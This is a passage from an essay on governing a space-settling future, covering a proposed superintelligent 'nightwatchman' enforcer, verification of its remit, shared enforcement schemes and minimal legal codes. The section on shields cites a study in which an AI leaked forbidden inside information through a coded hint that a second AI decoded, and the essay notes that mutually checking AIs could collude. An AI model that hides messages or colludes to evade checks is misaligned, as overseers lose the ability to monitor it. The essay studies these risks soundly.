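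Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires on Earth have held together with communication lags of up to about three months, roughly the time a nineteenth-century ship took to sail from England to Australia. The nearest star is more than four light-years away, so a one-way message would take about 17 times as long. Nobody knows how quickly a government's hold weakens as the delay grows, but messages to other galaxies would take millions of years, so the exact rate hardly matters there.

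Prevention therefore has to happen locally, in a huge number of places. Forethought expects billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems slowly diverging from the cultures that founded them. If each system had a one-in-a-billion chance of going badly wrong, about a million of them would. This reasoning works for astronomical suffering and wasteful races to grab resources, where the risk in each system is fairly independent of the others. It works less well for physical catastrophes. The usual example is vacuum decay, which would destroy all particles in a bubble growing at the speed of light. If physics rules it out, no civilisation could trigger it, however many tried. Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, puts the chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately at about 25 per cent.

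Distance also prevents cooperation that everyone would welcome. Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, agrees to run "hedonium" (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs digital copies of Earl. From so far away, Earl can't tell whether Andy's computers are running copies of him or more hedonium. If Andy cheats and the news takes two million years to arrive, Earl will have kept his side of the bargain all that time for nothing. Andy's other trading partners may take even longer to learn that he cheated.

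### What the nightwatchman would do

Under Forethought's proposal, every probe that leaves the Solar System to found a colony would carry a superintelligent nightwatchman. The idea builds on a passing suggestion in the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The supplement mentioned such an AI only as a way to stop colonies from seizing space resources that belong to others. Forethought's version would also enforce bans on destroying the universe and creating astronomical suffering.

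The nightwatchman's power depends on arriving first, before the colony has anything else, and it holds a decisive advantage as the colony grows. To keep that advantage, it may have to monitor the colony's industry and any new superintelligence built there. Each new superintelligence must either share the nightwatchman's aims or be unable to interfere with it. Every probe that leaves the colony must carry a copy of the nightwatchman, so the enforcer spreads as far as the settlers do. It also stops probes that break any rules people have agreed on against racing for resources.

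A slow probe, or one without machinery that can copy itself, poses no threat and would not need to carry a nightwatchman. Forethought would require a nightwatchman from the first probe that could win a race for space if it began one, or that is advanced enough to set off a galactic catastrophe, though nobody yet knows how capable such a probe would have to be. Sending the nightwatchman later would be risky because an established colony might outrun or overpower it. Launches of such probes might therefore have to wait until people have settled on the nightwatchman's design and rules, and perhaps until scientists know enough to say what it must guard against.

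Inside the colony, the nightwatchman or a delegate it trusts would probably need to be able to audit how people use computing power and other resources. Forethought compares this with the tags in Bostrom's Panopticon but hopes that the nightwatchman will need to watch only large-scale industry. This is plausible for interstellar probes, which presumably need big factories. Watching only large-scale industry is also more likely to be enough to prevent astronomical suffering, which needs an enormous amount of computing, than to enforce Yudkowsky's rule, since one tormented AI might fit on a desk. If somebody discovered a way to destroy the universe with a small laboratory, the nightwatchman would have to watch small laboratories as well.

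The settlers could also use the nightwatchman to enforce their own contracts. If Earl and Andy name it in their contract, the copy in each place can check that the man there is doing what he promised, and make him do it if he isn't. People could then make trades that wouldn't work without an enforcer. Forethought is less sure about letting it collect taxes for things such as scientific research, defence against aliens or impartial moral projects.

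The nightwatchmen would also take instructions from legitimate authorities. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, every copy would adopt it, and if someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, every copy would learn to look for it. Such updates would travel no faster than light, so news of a discovery in Andromeda would take more than two million years to reach us. Forethought hopes that updates about new dangers will rarely be necessary, because people will have learned most of the relevant physics before they leave the Solar System. Eventually the expansion of the universe will carry the most distant settlements out of reach of any message, and their nightwatchmen will have to work with the last instructions they received.

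The same expansion could eventually let the nightwatchmen switch themselves off. Once people have settled every star they can reach, and galaxies have drifted so far apart that nothing in one can affect another, a catastrophe in one galaxy can't spread. Forethought notes that, on plausible theories of cosmology, the vast majority of lives might come after this point, so only a small fraction of all people would ever live under surveillance. But somebody could then create a hell polis without interference, because isolating galaxies from each other doesn't protect the people inside them. Like Goertzel's 200-year limit, the plan also relies on an entity that nobody can defeat to give up its power on schedule.

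### Lock-in, shared bugs and surveillance

Forethought raises several objections to its own proposal, starting with the fact that launching the nightwatchmen is a lock-in event. A code that forbids too much and is hard to change could permanently close off moral and social progress, while rogue actors will get around or rewrite one that forbids too little or is too easy to change. Forethought suggests that the proposal may be close to the least lock-in that could avoid catastrophe. But it compares the proposal with two much more controlling futures, one that fills space with hedonium and one in which a wise AI makes every important decision. The nightwatchman looks more restrained than either, but this doesn't show that a design with less lock-in would fail to avoid catastrophe.

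A second problem is that identical nightwatchmen would all share the same bugs. Each nightwatchman can overpower the people around it, so a shared flaw would endanger every colony at once. Designers could build many kinds of nightwatchman to enforce the same code, but that makes it more likely that at least one kind is faulty.

Suppose each nightwatchman design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that none is safe. If the colonies are divided equally among 100 independent designs, the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to about 63 per cent, but each flaw affects only a hundredth of the colonies. On average, 1 per cent of colonies have a flawed nightwatchman in both cases. Variety is attractive if a failure harms only the colony where it happens, because it makes a total loss almost impossible. But if one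 rogue colony can destroy everybody, variety makes losing everything likely instead of unlikely. Forethought wants the nightwatchman to guard against both kinds of failure, so no single amount of variety is best for all its duties.

The third objection is to the surveillance itself, which some people would find incompatible with freedom, self-determination or privacy even if it worked well. The nightwatchman has to detect superweapons, unauthorised spacecraft and attempts to remove its future ability to monitor and enforce. The last of these duties is hard to keep narrow. A secret weapons programme is clearly such an attempt, but a political movement to abolish the nightwatchman might also be one, or might later become one. Goertzel's Nanny and Tegmark's gatekeeper have similar orders to prevent rivals. An enforcer that must never lose its advantage has reason to monitor almost anything that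 could someday threaten it, even if its official list of crimes is short.

### Whether anyone can guarantee a narrow remit

Forethought does not think people should trust any government with such power today, since tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits. Forethought says it "would probably oppose" the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code.

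Forethought accepts that nobody can achieve perfect reliability today, but hopes that backups, error correction and software mathematically proven correct may eventually make it possible.

Posting several nightwatchmen in each star system to watch one another might not help much if they all had the same design. A shared goal could be enough for them to exceed their authority together, even if none of them sought power for its own sake.

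A company can withdraw an AI system that it finds exceeding its authority, as long as the company still controls the system. Once a nightwatchman had reached another star with a decisive advantage, nobody could withdraw it, so the guarantee that it will stay within its authority has to be in place before launch.

Testing can't supply such a guarantee, because a machine may behave well in every test and badly in a situation that nobody tried. The alternative is *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Engineers have done this for real software, including the operating system core seL4, which has fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Modern AI systems are much harder to verify because their behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows what each one does. Researchers can prove some limited facts about neural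 networks, such as that slightly altering a particular image won't change how a small network labels it, but this is very far from proving that a superintelligence will never exceed its authority.

Better tools, including AI systems that write proofs, may make verification much easier, but people would still have to decide what to prove. An engineer could plausibly state a rule such as "No probe leaves without a copy on board" precisely. Doing the same for "Do not create astronomical suffering" would first require agreement on which computations suffer. If the agreed definition were wrong, a perfect proof that the nightwatchman obeys it would make the mistake permanent.

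Designers might not have to prove everything about the AI. Forethought quotes a comment by Avi Parrack, who imagines an enforcer built from intelligent but provably safe entities, narrow mechanisms and protocols, or a mixture of the two. In a mixed design, an AI too complex to verify might propose actions while a small verified program controls which of them it can carry out. This would be useful where a simple program can distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones. But destroying a factory that makes superweapons involves the same physical steps as destroying one that makes printing presses for the opposition, so the program would have to rely on somebody's account of what the factory was for.

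Forethought also points to *structured transparency*, arranging an inspection so that the inspector learns one fact and nothing else. For example, an airport sniffer dog can reveal that a suitcase contains explosives without showing anyone the rest of the contents. Similarly, cryptographers can prove that a calculation followed certain rules without disclosing the data, though producing the proof usually takes many times more work than the calculation. Andy might use such a proof to show that he was running copies of Earl while keeping the rest of his affairs private.

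Such proofs cover only the computers that people declare. The nightwatchman would still have to inspect buildings, power supplies and chip factories to rule out undeclared ones. A deeper difficulty is that structured transparency only protects people from an inspector who can't simply break open the suitcase, and the nightwatchman, by design, can overpower everyone in the colony. Its inspections would stay narrow only if the machine were built to keep them narrow, which is the guarantee Forethought was looking for in the first place.

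Forethought's condition is therefore unmet for now, and the natural response is to delay the probes until somebody can meet it. Enforcing that delay would mean stopping every state, company and wealthy individual in the Solar System from launching a capable probe early, possibly for a very long time. Until a trustworthy nightwatchman exists, that job falls to human governments, perhaps using the same surveillance tools that Forethought says nobody should trust them with.

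## Enforcement shared among many holders of power

If no government deserves the power to police everyone, an obvious alternative is to split that power up. Several writers want a few rules to bind every community but would divide enforcement among governments, companies, voters or AI systems that can check one another. A would-be tyrant then has no single office to capture. The drawback is that several parties must agree before anyone acts, even when one of them is causing the problem.

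### Markets and democracy in layers

In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that the far future needs adapted versions of familiar institutions more than a new kind of authority. Markets would allocate resources, and democratic governments would correct market failures. They picture a settled cosmos in which some planets govern themselves with little outside input, while large regions of space agree on basic constitutional rules for dealing with one another peacefully. There would be many layers of federation, with wider layers demanding less of their members.

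Goldstein and Salib identify the conditions that each standard argument for markets and democracy depends on, and ask whether advanced AI, an industrial explosion or space settlement would remove them. One argument for markets is that prices reveal knowledge people can't put into words. A woman may not know what a shorter commute is worth to her until she has to choose between two flats. This argument survives because, although an AI planner could process far more data than Soviet planners could, much of that data might never exist without prices and choices.

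They think the argument that large electorates make accurate judgements will weaken, because individuals with good AI tools might do nearly as well alone. Another argument for democracy gets stronger, which is that voters can notice when things are going badly and remove the people in charge without knowing the best policy. This ability matters more when the future is harder to predict and a dictator might live for a very long time.

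The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on William MacAskill's essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), points out that economists' theorems about efficient markets guarantee less than people often suppose. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and a world where one person has everything and eight billion are miserable can pass that test. A good outcome therefore often depends mostly on redistribution. Goldstein and Salib include redistribution, but somebody has to make the rich accept it.

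This argument relies on a model by Acemoglu and Robinson in which a poor majority might revolt. The rich could offer to share their wealth, but the poor know that the offer may lapse once the danger passes, so they may revolt anyway. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because a vote is hard to take back. If revolt became impossible, the rich would lose this reason to share power. Goldstein and Salib reply that new weapons may make citizens more dangerous to their rulers, citing Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. They add that the AIs a ruler depends on may make demands of their own. But a minimal code would have to suppress weapons that let a few citizens threaten a state, and an enforcer that succeeded would remove some of the leverage that makes rulers share power.

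A larger gap concerns catastrophes. Goldstein and Salib expect most externalities (harms or benefits to people outside a transaction) to stay local, as the risk of a car crash does, and they expect better measurement to make harmful ones easier to tax. But a plague spreads, and nobody could collect enough tax from its maker afterwards to cover the harm. The federation would need a strict ban on such things in its widest layer, which is also the layer that demands least. A layer can have very few rules and still enforce them strictly, but Goldstein and Salib do not explain who would inspect a planet that refused.

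Elections would also need protection from mass-produced voters. If every AI had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters and win. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely serve a human's wishes, capping the AIs' total share of the vote, or limiting how fast they reproduce, and entrenching these rules in a constitution. If a federation gave out seats by population, it would have to enforce the rules in every community, because a single community that broke them could outvote the rest. So even this design may need a universal rule about copying minds, as Yudkowsky's Sysop did.

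They are also sceptical about lock-in. The scenario in *AGI and Lock-in* requires an institution with uncontested economic and military dominance. No such institution has ever existed, and they doubt that members of a plural society would agree to create one. But a state or company that reached superintelligence well ahead of its rivals might gain that dominance without anyone's agreement, and the federation would then have to stop it or obey it.

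### Viatopia and the long reflection

Goldstein and Salib call two rival proposals "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning they sound liberal in the abstract but could require illiberal measures in practice. One is MacAskill's *viatopia*. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines this as a halfway stage from which society is heading towards one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what it looks like. MacAskill compares aiming for viatopia to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where they should be going. A viatopia might have material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, and forms of debate in which better ideas win over time, though he calls this list provisional. In a footnote, he specifies that a viatopia's expected value must be at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome".

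Goldstein and Salib test this threshold with two strategies. In one, a well-meaning clique seizes power and has a 20 per cent chance of creating a society worth 50 per cent of the physical maximum. In the other, liberal institutions are certain to produce a society worth 45 per cent. If failure counts as zero, the coup has an expected value of 10 per cent of the maximum, but it offers the only chance of reaching the threshold. Goldstein and Salib aren't certain which strategy a viatopian should choose.

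The example is a weaker objection than it looks, because MacAskill's benchmark is an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, rather than the physical maximum. If that outcome were worth 80 per cent of the physical maximum, the liberal society would score 56 per cent of the benchmark and count as a viatopia. MacAskill also treats the whole history of a society as part of the outcome, so people who think a coup makes whatever follows worse can rate that outcome lower. Defining a good waystation also doesn't oblige anybody to gamble on reaching it. MacAskill suggests that readers could interpret Nozick's framework and Alexander's Archipelago as viatopias, and Goldstein and Salib accept that their own liberalism might be another. Their complaint that such proposals neglect institutions is stronger, since MacAskill's definition doesn't specify who would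 keep a viatopia stable.

The *long reflection* requires more of an enforcer. In passages of *The Precipice* (2020) that *Reading List Preview* (2022) reproduces, Ord describes a period after humanity has made itself safe from catastrophe, when people work out which future would be best. If they can't all agree, they look for the best way to reconcile the remaining views. Ord guesses that it would be worth spending centuries or more on this before making any major irreversible change. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years without moving to the stars. In one, he suggests a million years.

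An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year will be roughly 360 times larger in 200 years. Goldstein and Salib doubt that people could spend two centuries preparing for a change that was already happening. People would first have to block even modest growth, perhaps by banning AI development and space settlement. If the long reflection just means the debate that liberal societies have been having for centuries, it isn't clear what its supporters want to add.

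The best reply is that Ord and MacAskill ask people to postpone only irreversible steps, which leaves room for considerable ordinary growth on Earth. MacAskill now adds that the reflection may not need to last long, because superintelligent AI could do a lot of thinking quickly. This helps less than it seems to, since the same AI could also speed up growth. Goldstein and Salib also worry about a version in which an AI does the reflecting and society has to obey its verdict. MacAskill had already rejected that idea in one of the interviews as "quite a reckless thing to do". He would have AIs supply arguments and leave the judgement to people, or at least have people hand it over to AIs very gradually.

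That still leaves the problem of early launches, which the nightwatchman plan faces too. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker questions whether humanity could sustain a long reflection. Somebody would also have to decide when it was over. The researcher Wei Dai, commenting on MacAskill's essay, notes that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so whoever had the authority to end the debate would hold a great deal of power.

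### Shields and mutual restraint

Even building a single enforcer would be dangerous. In *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson warn that if somebody seems about to create an AI capable of taking over the world, rival military powers have a reason to attack first, even if such an AI is impossible, as long as they believe it can be built. Anyone building a nightwatchman would face the same danger, however limited its code, because rivals would have to take those limits on trust.

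They would rather have many AIs and institutions hold one another in check. They take from the US Constitution the principle that each office should have the least power its job requires, and they count the resulting friction as an advantage. They also compare their ideal with seL4, a verified operating system core that applies a few simple rules while separate programs do the specialised work. This comparison supports having a minimal centre more than having none, because every program on the machine depends on that core.

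*Gaming the Future* also discusses the *active shield*, an idea from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). An active shield is an automated defence that detects and disables threats such as self-copying weapons, with built-in limits that make it hard to use for attack. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson want many parties to hold such shields. If three neighbouring states each had one, a state that secretly converted its shield into a weapon would have to get past the other two shields. This could work well against weapons that defenders can detect and stop in time, but it would do little against Bostrom's easily made nuclear bomb, which destroys a city before any shield can respond.

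The checks also fail if the AIs collude. The Foresight chapter describes a study by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had been told not to disclose negative inside information about Microsoft. When somebody asked it for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers saw nothing odd, but a second AI decoded the hint and changed its advice. If AIs that guard one another can exchange messages like that, three shields might act as a single shield and stop checking one another.

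Theorists usually contrast hierarchy, where one authority commands the rest, with anarchy, where separate powers have no authority above them. In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney describes *negarchy*, in which members use common institutions to restrain one another and prevent both. The early United States is one of his main examples. Unlike powers in a simple balance of power, members of a negarchy accept binding limits on themselves as well as arming against others. Deudney also argues that the right scale for such a union depends on how easily people can do violence to one another, so weapons that can reach anywhere on Earth call for global restraints. But a member with a decisive advantage could ignore every restraint, so the others have to act before any member gains such an advantage.

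### Shared control of AI developers

The first developer of superintelligence might gain that kind of advantage. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop it and that people and governments around the world be able to buy shares. The host government, probably that of the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom points out that an American state project would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population from ownership. Foreign elites who had invested in the companies would also have less reason to sabotage them. Ownership would still be very unequal, and voting power could be even more so. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, founders and other key parties hold shares with 1,000 votes each, while an ordinary share has one.

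Under this model, the host could ban a dangerous product or halt development until the company met safety standards. Other governments could keep the product out of their own markets, vote their shares, or seize data centres on their territory if the host broke its promises. Bostrom also describes a technical safeguard in which several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signal to the company's American data centres, which stop working if too few signals arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the machines. The keys would let countries halt the project without giving anyone the power to direct it. The safeguard would work only if the host, which controls the land under the data centres, could not remove it.

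None of this would bind a rival developer in another country or a private group with a pathogen. Bostrom presents the model mainly as a stopgap for the period before full superintelligence, and expects that governance may need fundamental changes after that.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes closer to creating an enforcer. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that built a global satellite network and gave members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would fund a joint project and ban frontier AI training outside it. Other countries that respected the ban would get a share of the profits and access to some of the AI, and countries that broke it would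 lose all AI-related trade. Forethought presents the plan as a work in progress and expects many specifics to be wrong.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes follow equity, so the United States could take most decisions alone. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including enforcement. The other countries could hold at most 48 per cent, so they could not formally vote to punish the United States against its will.

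The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to consent to major decisions, so any four of the nine could block one. But the draft treaty omits this condition, so the United States could outvote all the other founders if enough later members took its side. The real restraints on the United States would be physical: half the data centres would be in other founders' territory, every founder's leadership would have access to kill switches, and, if the technology allowed it, six founders would have to cooperate to decrypt the AI model.

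Such a project could police very large training runs fairly well, because these runs need advanced chips and the founders control much of the supply chain. It would have little control over a country that could make its own chips, or over dangerous work that needs few of them. Excluding a country from trade also requires every member to give up profitable sales to it.

### How shared enforcers could act in time

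Bostrom doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with a rapid leap to superintelligence. He compares the task to a military campaign, which depends on field commanders who can use their own judgement. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials working inside the company, or an oversight board that monitors it continuously. These arrangements would speed up regulation by giving a few people more discretion, whereas Duettmann, Miller and Peterson want friction because it limits what a few people can do.

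A sensible voting rule can reduce this conflict. Suppose nine countries must decide whether to act in a real emergency, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing. If all nine must agree, they will act only 39 per cent of the time. If six are enough, they will act 99 per cent of the time. Requiring six votes also protects against false alarms. If each country had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly voting to act, six or more would do so in fewer than one case in 10,000. These figures assume that the countries err independently. If eight rely on the ninth for intelligence, one bad report could mislead them all.

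The members could also set different thresholds for different acts. Two or three members might be enough to pause a training run for a week, while a permanent ban or an attack on a factory would take many more. Hostile members might then pause a rival's work repeatedly, so the rules would have to limit how often they could do so. For a threat that leaves no time to vote, the members would have to agree on the response beforehand and let a duty officer or a machine carry it out. The officer, or whoever controlled the machine, would then hold some of the power that the design was meant to divide.

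Vetoes are harder to deal with when the suspect is a member. Forethought expects a project under the United Nations to be vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council, where each permanent member can veto action against itself. A rule could bar the accused from voting, but a strong state might still ignore the result. The other members would need to control something that state depends on. If the accused were the United States, for instance, the Netherlands could stop supplying the machines that make the most advanced chips, but the chips the United States already owned would keep working.

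### What exists in late 2026

No existing institution comes close to these designs. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, September 2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

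A few days earlier, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel could help each side avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, which would reduce the danger of a first strike. It gives neither side a right to inspect the other's laboratories or a way to shut them down. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, October 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*), but that is an American body with no authority over other states.

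Binding rules on AI are appearing within single jurisdictions. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). New York can enforce the act against developers within its legal reach, but it cannot bind another country's government.

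## What the centre forbids, and how reliably it must prevent it

People have to settle what a central authority will forbid before they give it the power to bind every government. Forethought's code has three rules: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe and don't create astronomical suffering. The scenario *AI 2040* also rules out slavery and torture, and most designs ban attacks on other communities. Some of these prohibitions need far more surveillance than others.

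### From invasion to mass suffering

A ban on aggression protects communities from one another. Enforcing it takes little surveillance, since the victims of an invasion will usually report it, and the centre can mostly limit its monitoring to borders, armed forces and the occasional disputed cyberattack. Punishing invaders afterwards can also deter invasion, if the centre can make them withdraw and pay compensation. Punishment is not enough when the first strike destroys the victim, or when conquest makes the aggressor strong enough to defy the centre, so the centre would probably have to cap the size of armies in advance.

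The centre has to ban weapons that could kill everybody and prevent people from making them, because punishment would come too late and might not deter those most willing to use them. The ban protects everyone alive, including the weapon's builders, and everyone who might live later. How far the centre must look inside communities depends on how hard the weapon is to make. It might have to inspect a few dozen enrichment plants or, for the easily made bomb that Bostrom imagines, every kitchen. The ban also has to cover well-meaning people whose experiments could go wrong. Forethought cites Jordan Stone's catalogue of ways one civilisation might recklessly or deliberately destroy all the others it can reach, though the science behind them is uncertain.

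This rule is hard to write down safely. People need to read it to obey it, but a precise list of forbidden experiments would tell a would-be destroyer where to start. The centre might have to keep part of the code secret, and then outsiders could no longer check that the code was short.

A limit on wasteful races protects people who arrive later or expand more slowly. Forethought worries that a race in which settlers burn up stars to speed up their probes would also favour settlers with "locust" values, who want only to acquire and consume. It admits that nobody knows whether settlers could harvest a star fast enough for this to matter. The centre could watch for launches and huge power plants, which are hard to hide, and leave homes and small laboratories alone. On a single planet it could fine a cheat or confiscate the winnings, as governments do with illegal fishing. It can't restore a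 star's energy once it has been spent, but one cheat wastes only part of the total supply. The bigger danger is that other settlers will see the cheat succeed and join in.

Bans on slavery and torture protect people from their own communities, so the centre can't enforce them by watching borders. It needs some way to talk to people privately, or at least an office that victims can reach. Slave owners usually want to make money, so the threat of punishment would deter many of them. The centre can also free and compensate survivors, but it can't give back the years they lost, and it will never hear from victims who die before they can reach it. Catching every case of torture would mean monitoring every private room, and a centre that refuses to do that has to accept that some victims won't be rescued.

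Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts suffering on a vast scale by cause. It may be an unintended result of pursuing some large goal, be inflicted deliberately by agents with a lot of resources, or arise from natural processes. A ban on cruelty would cover only the deliberate harm. To prevent the unintended kind, the centre would have to examine ordinary industry, such as a company that tests its products on billions of simulated customers and has never asked whether they feel anything. When suffering arises naturally, nobody has broken a rule, so the centre would need a duty to rescue, which is a much bigger job than enforcing a ban.

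The victims might be digital minds with no neighbours, no vote and no means of complaining. The centre would have to find them itself, by auditing large computers as the nightwatchman would. It would also have to be quick, because a million minds running a thousand times faster than a human brain would together live through about 2.7 million years in a day.

### Harm, strictly and loosely

The usual justification for a short code is John Stuart Mill's *harm principle*, from *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote that self-protection is the "sole end" that justifies interfering with anybody's liberty (quoted in MIT Technology Review's *The Incompleteness of the Harm Principle*, 2013). Society may stop you from hurting others but may not force you to do something merely because it would be good for you.

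What the principle lets a government forbid depends on what counts as "harm". A baker who opens a better shop may ruin her rival, but Mill didn't think society owed the rival any protection. Alexander distinguishes two readings. Under the Strict Principle of Harm, a government may act against little besides violence and theft. Under the Loose Principle, it may also act against complicated indirect harms, such as tobacco advertisements that lead more people to smoke or films that make viewers despise women.

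Under the loose reading, a short list of prohibitions grows even if everyone is honest. Suppose the code forbids only attacks by one community on another. A community then points out that its neighbour's schools teach contempt for its religion, and that some of the pupils will grow up to attack its members. If the centre accepts this argument, it needs a rule about schools, and also rules about sermons and films, which have similar effects. If poverty makes young men violent, it needs a rule about welfare too. Alexander gives examples from both sides of American politics: one person wants to ban gay marriage because it might spread disease, while another wants to ban private schools because some might teach hatred of gay people.

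Alexander argues that disputes over whether a way of life indirectly damages society never end, even if the centre examines the evidence for each claim. Religious toleration brought peace because Catholics and Protestants no longer had to agree on which religion was correct. If the centre has to rule on these disputes, every community must win its case to keep its customs, and the powerful communities will usually win.

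But the strict reading is too narrow for the code, which bans some acts because of their risks or indirect harms. Someone who keeps plague in a sealed flask hasn't injured anyone yet, and a settler who burns up an unclaimed star hasn't robbed anyone. A centre that followed the strict reading consistently would have to allow both, though these are the kinds of acts it most needs to stop. A closed list is probably better. The centre would enforce bans on named acts and have no general power to prevent harm, however good the argument for a new ban.

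Even a closed list needs interpretation, which can broaden its terms. The essay *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* considers a plan to hand out space resources in stages, which people could exploit by producing many descendants who share their aims. In the discussion below the essay, its author suggests that forcing such aims on one's offspring could violate the scenario's "Universal Rights". That may be right, but a short list of rights would then also regulate how people raise their children.

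The essay *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* gives a practical reason to keep the centre's mandate narrow. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. If activists used it to promote feminism or gay rights in Iran, the essay argues, the agency would lose its credibility and Iran would get nuclear weapons without becoming feminist. This is untested, but governments plausibly admit inspectors more readily when they know what the inspectors are looking for. The essay also says UniGov has one job, protecting people's right to leave. Alexander gave it at least five, so even an advocate of narrow mandates can overlook how many jobs a central body has been given.

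### Losses that break no rule

Some indirect harms are hard to dismiss as moral panic. In *Local Diversity and Polycentric Democracy*, the philosopher Ryan Muldoon describes losses to third parties when people sort themselves into towns and clubs that suit them. He thinks this sorting is a promising way to handle deep disagreement, but objects that its supporters often present it as having no downsides.

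Towns compete for teachers, for example, and no single town has much effect on how many people train to teach. A rich town can pay more, so the better teachers go there, and children in poorer towns grow up to earn less. Employers are drawn to rich towns too. All this can happen without any rich resident intending harm. Muldoon objects that the rich outbid the poor for the things that would help the poor become less poor. He stresses that he isn't claiming the rich owe the poor a subsidy.

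People can also do damage by leaving. A school, a fire station and a police force have high fixed costs. If they cost $5 million a year and 1,000 households share the bill equally, each pays $5,000. If 400 households leave, each of the rest must pay more than $8,300, which gives them a reason to leave too. Muldoon expects the people with the most money to leave first. Those who remain may have liked the town as it was, and by the time it fails they may no longer be able to afford to move.

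Clubs create other problems. Some golf clubs admit far fewer members than they have room for, apparently because exclusivity is part of what they sell. A homeowners' association, which sets rules and provides services for a neighbourhood, may go further. If it has its own pool, it may campaign against a public one because its members don't want to pay twice. Muldoon thinks some members would even pay more to swim without neighbours from outside the association.

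His remedies include help with moving, a public clearing house that makes it easier to start rival clubs, and an end to tax exemptions for associations that duplicate public services. He concedes that help with moving might empty a failing town faster, and that there may be no good solution to the collapse.

These losses matter for the code because the victims cannot vote out the people whose choices ruined their town, who belong to a different electorate. Only the minimal centre would have authority over both towns, so people would take their complaints there. The centre could reject the complaints and leave real injuries without a remedy, or it could gradually take on taxation, housing and schools.

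### Sen's theorem with two communities

People may also object to what goes on next door when it costs them nothing at all. The economist Amartya Sen showed that such objections create a logical problem for anyone who wants to respect both liberty and unanimous wishes. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considers three modest requirements for ranking the options open to a society:

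- **Any preferences.** The method must work whatever people happen to want.
- **The Pareto principle.** If everybody prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher. (The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto.)
- **Minimal liberty.** At least two people each have at least one private matter that they alone decide, such as whether to sleep on their back or their belly.

No method can meet all three. The proof also works if each "person" is a community. Suppose that a touring company has one free night to perform a blasphemous comedy. It can play at the strict religious order, play at the free-trade port or not perform.

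The order's first choice is no performance. Its second is to host the play itself, where the audience will hate it, and its last is to let the port host the play and enjoy it. The port's first choice is for the order to host the play, because it might make the monks less strict. Its second is to host the play itself, and its last is no performance.

| Options compared | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
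| Play at the order, or no play | The order, because only its own stage is affected | No play ranks higher |
| Play at the port, or no play | The port, for the same reason | Play at the port ranks higher |
| Play at the order, or play at the port | Both agree | Play at the order ranks higher |

The ranking is therefore circular. The order's stage beats the port's stage, the port's stage beats no play, and no play beats the order's stage. Whichever option the centre picks, another beats it under a principle the centre has promised to respect. Econlib lays out the same cycle in Sen's own example, which used a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

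The two private matters share an option here, but the same problem arises when they don't. Suppose the order alone decides between *w* and *x* and prefers *w*, while the port alone decides between *y* and *z* and prefers *y*. If both prefer *x* to *y* and *z* to *w*, then *w* beats *x*, *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z*, and *z* beats *w*. If both communities had the final say over the same pair of options, they could contradict each other. These cases cover every possibility, which completes the proof.

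If the centre leaves each community to run its own stage, the order refuses the play and the port accepts it, though both would have preferred the reverse. The conflict arises only when communities have what the economist Julian Blau called "nosy" preferences, meaning preferences about other people's private business. These would be common among self-governing communities, since people who start a community to escape something often dislike it elsewhere too.

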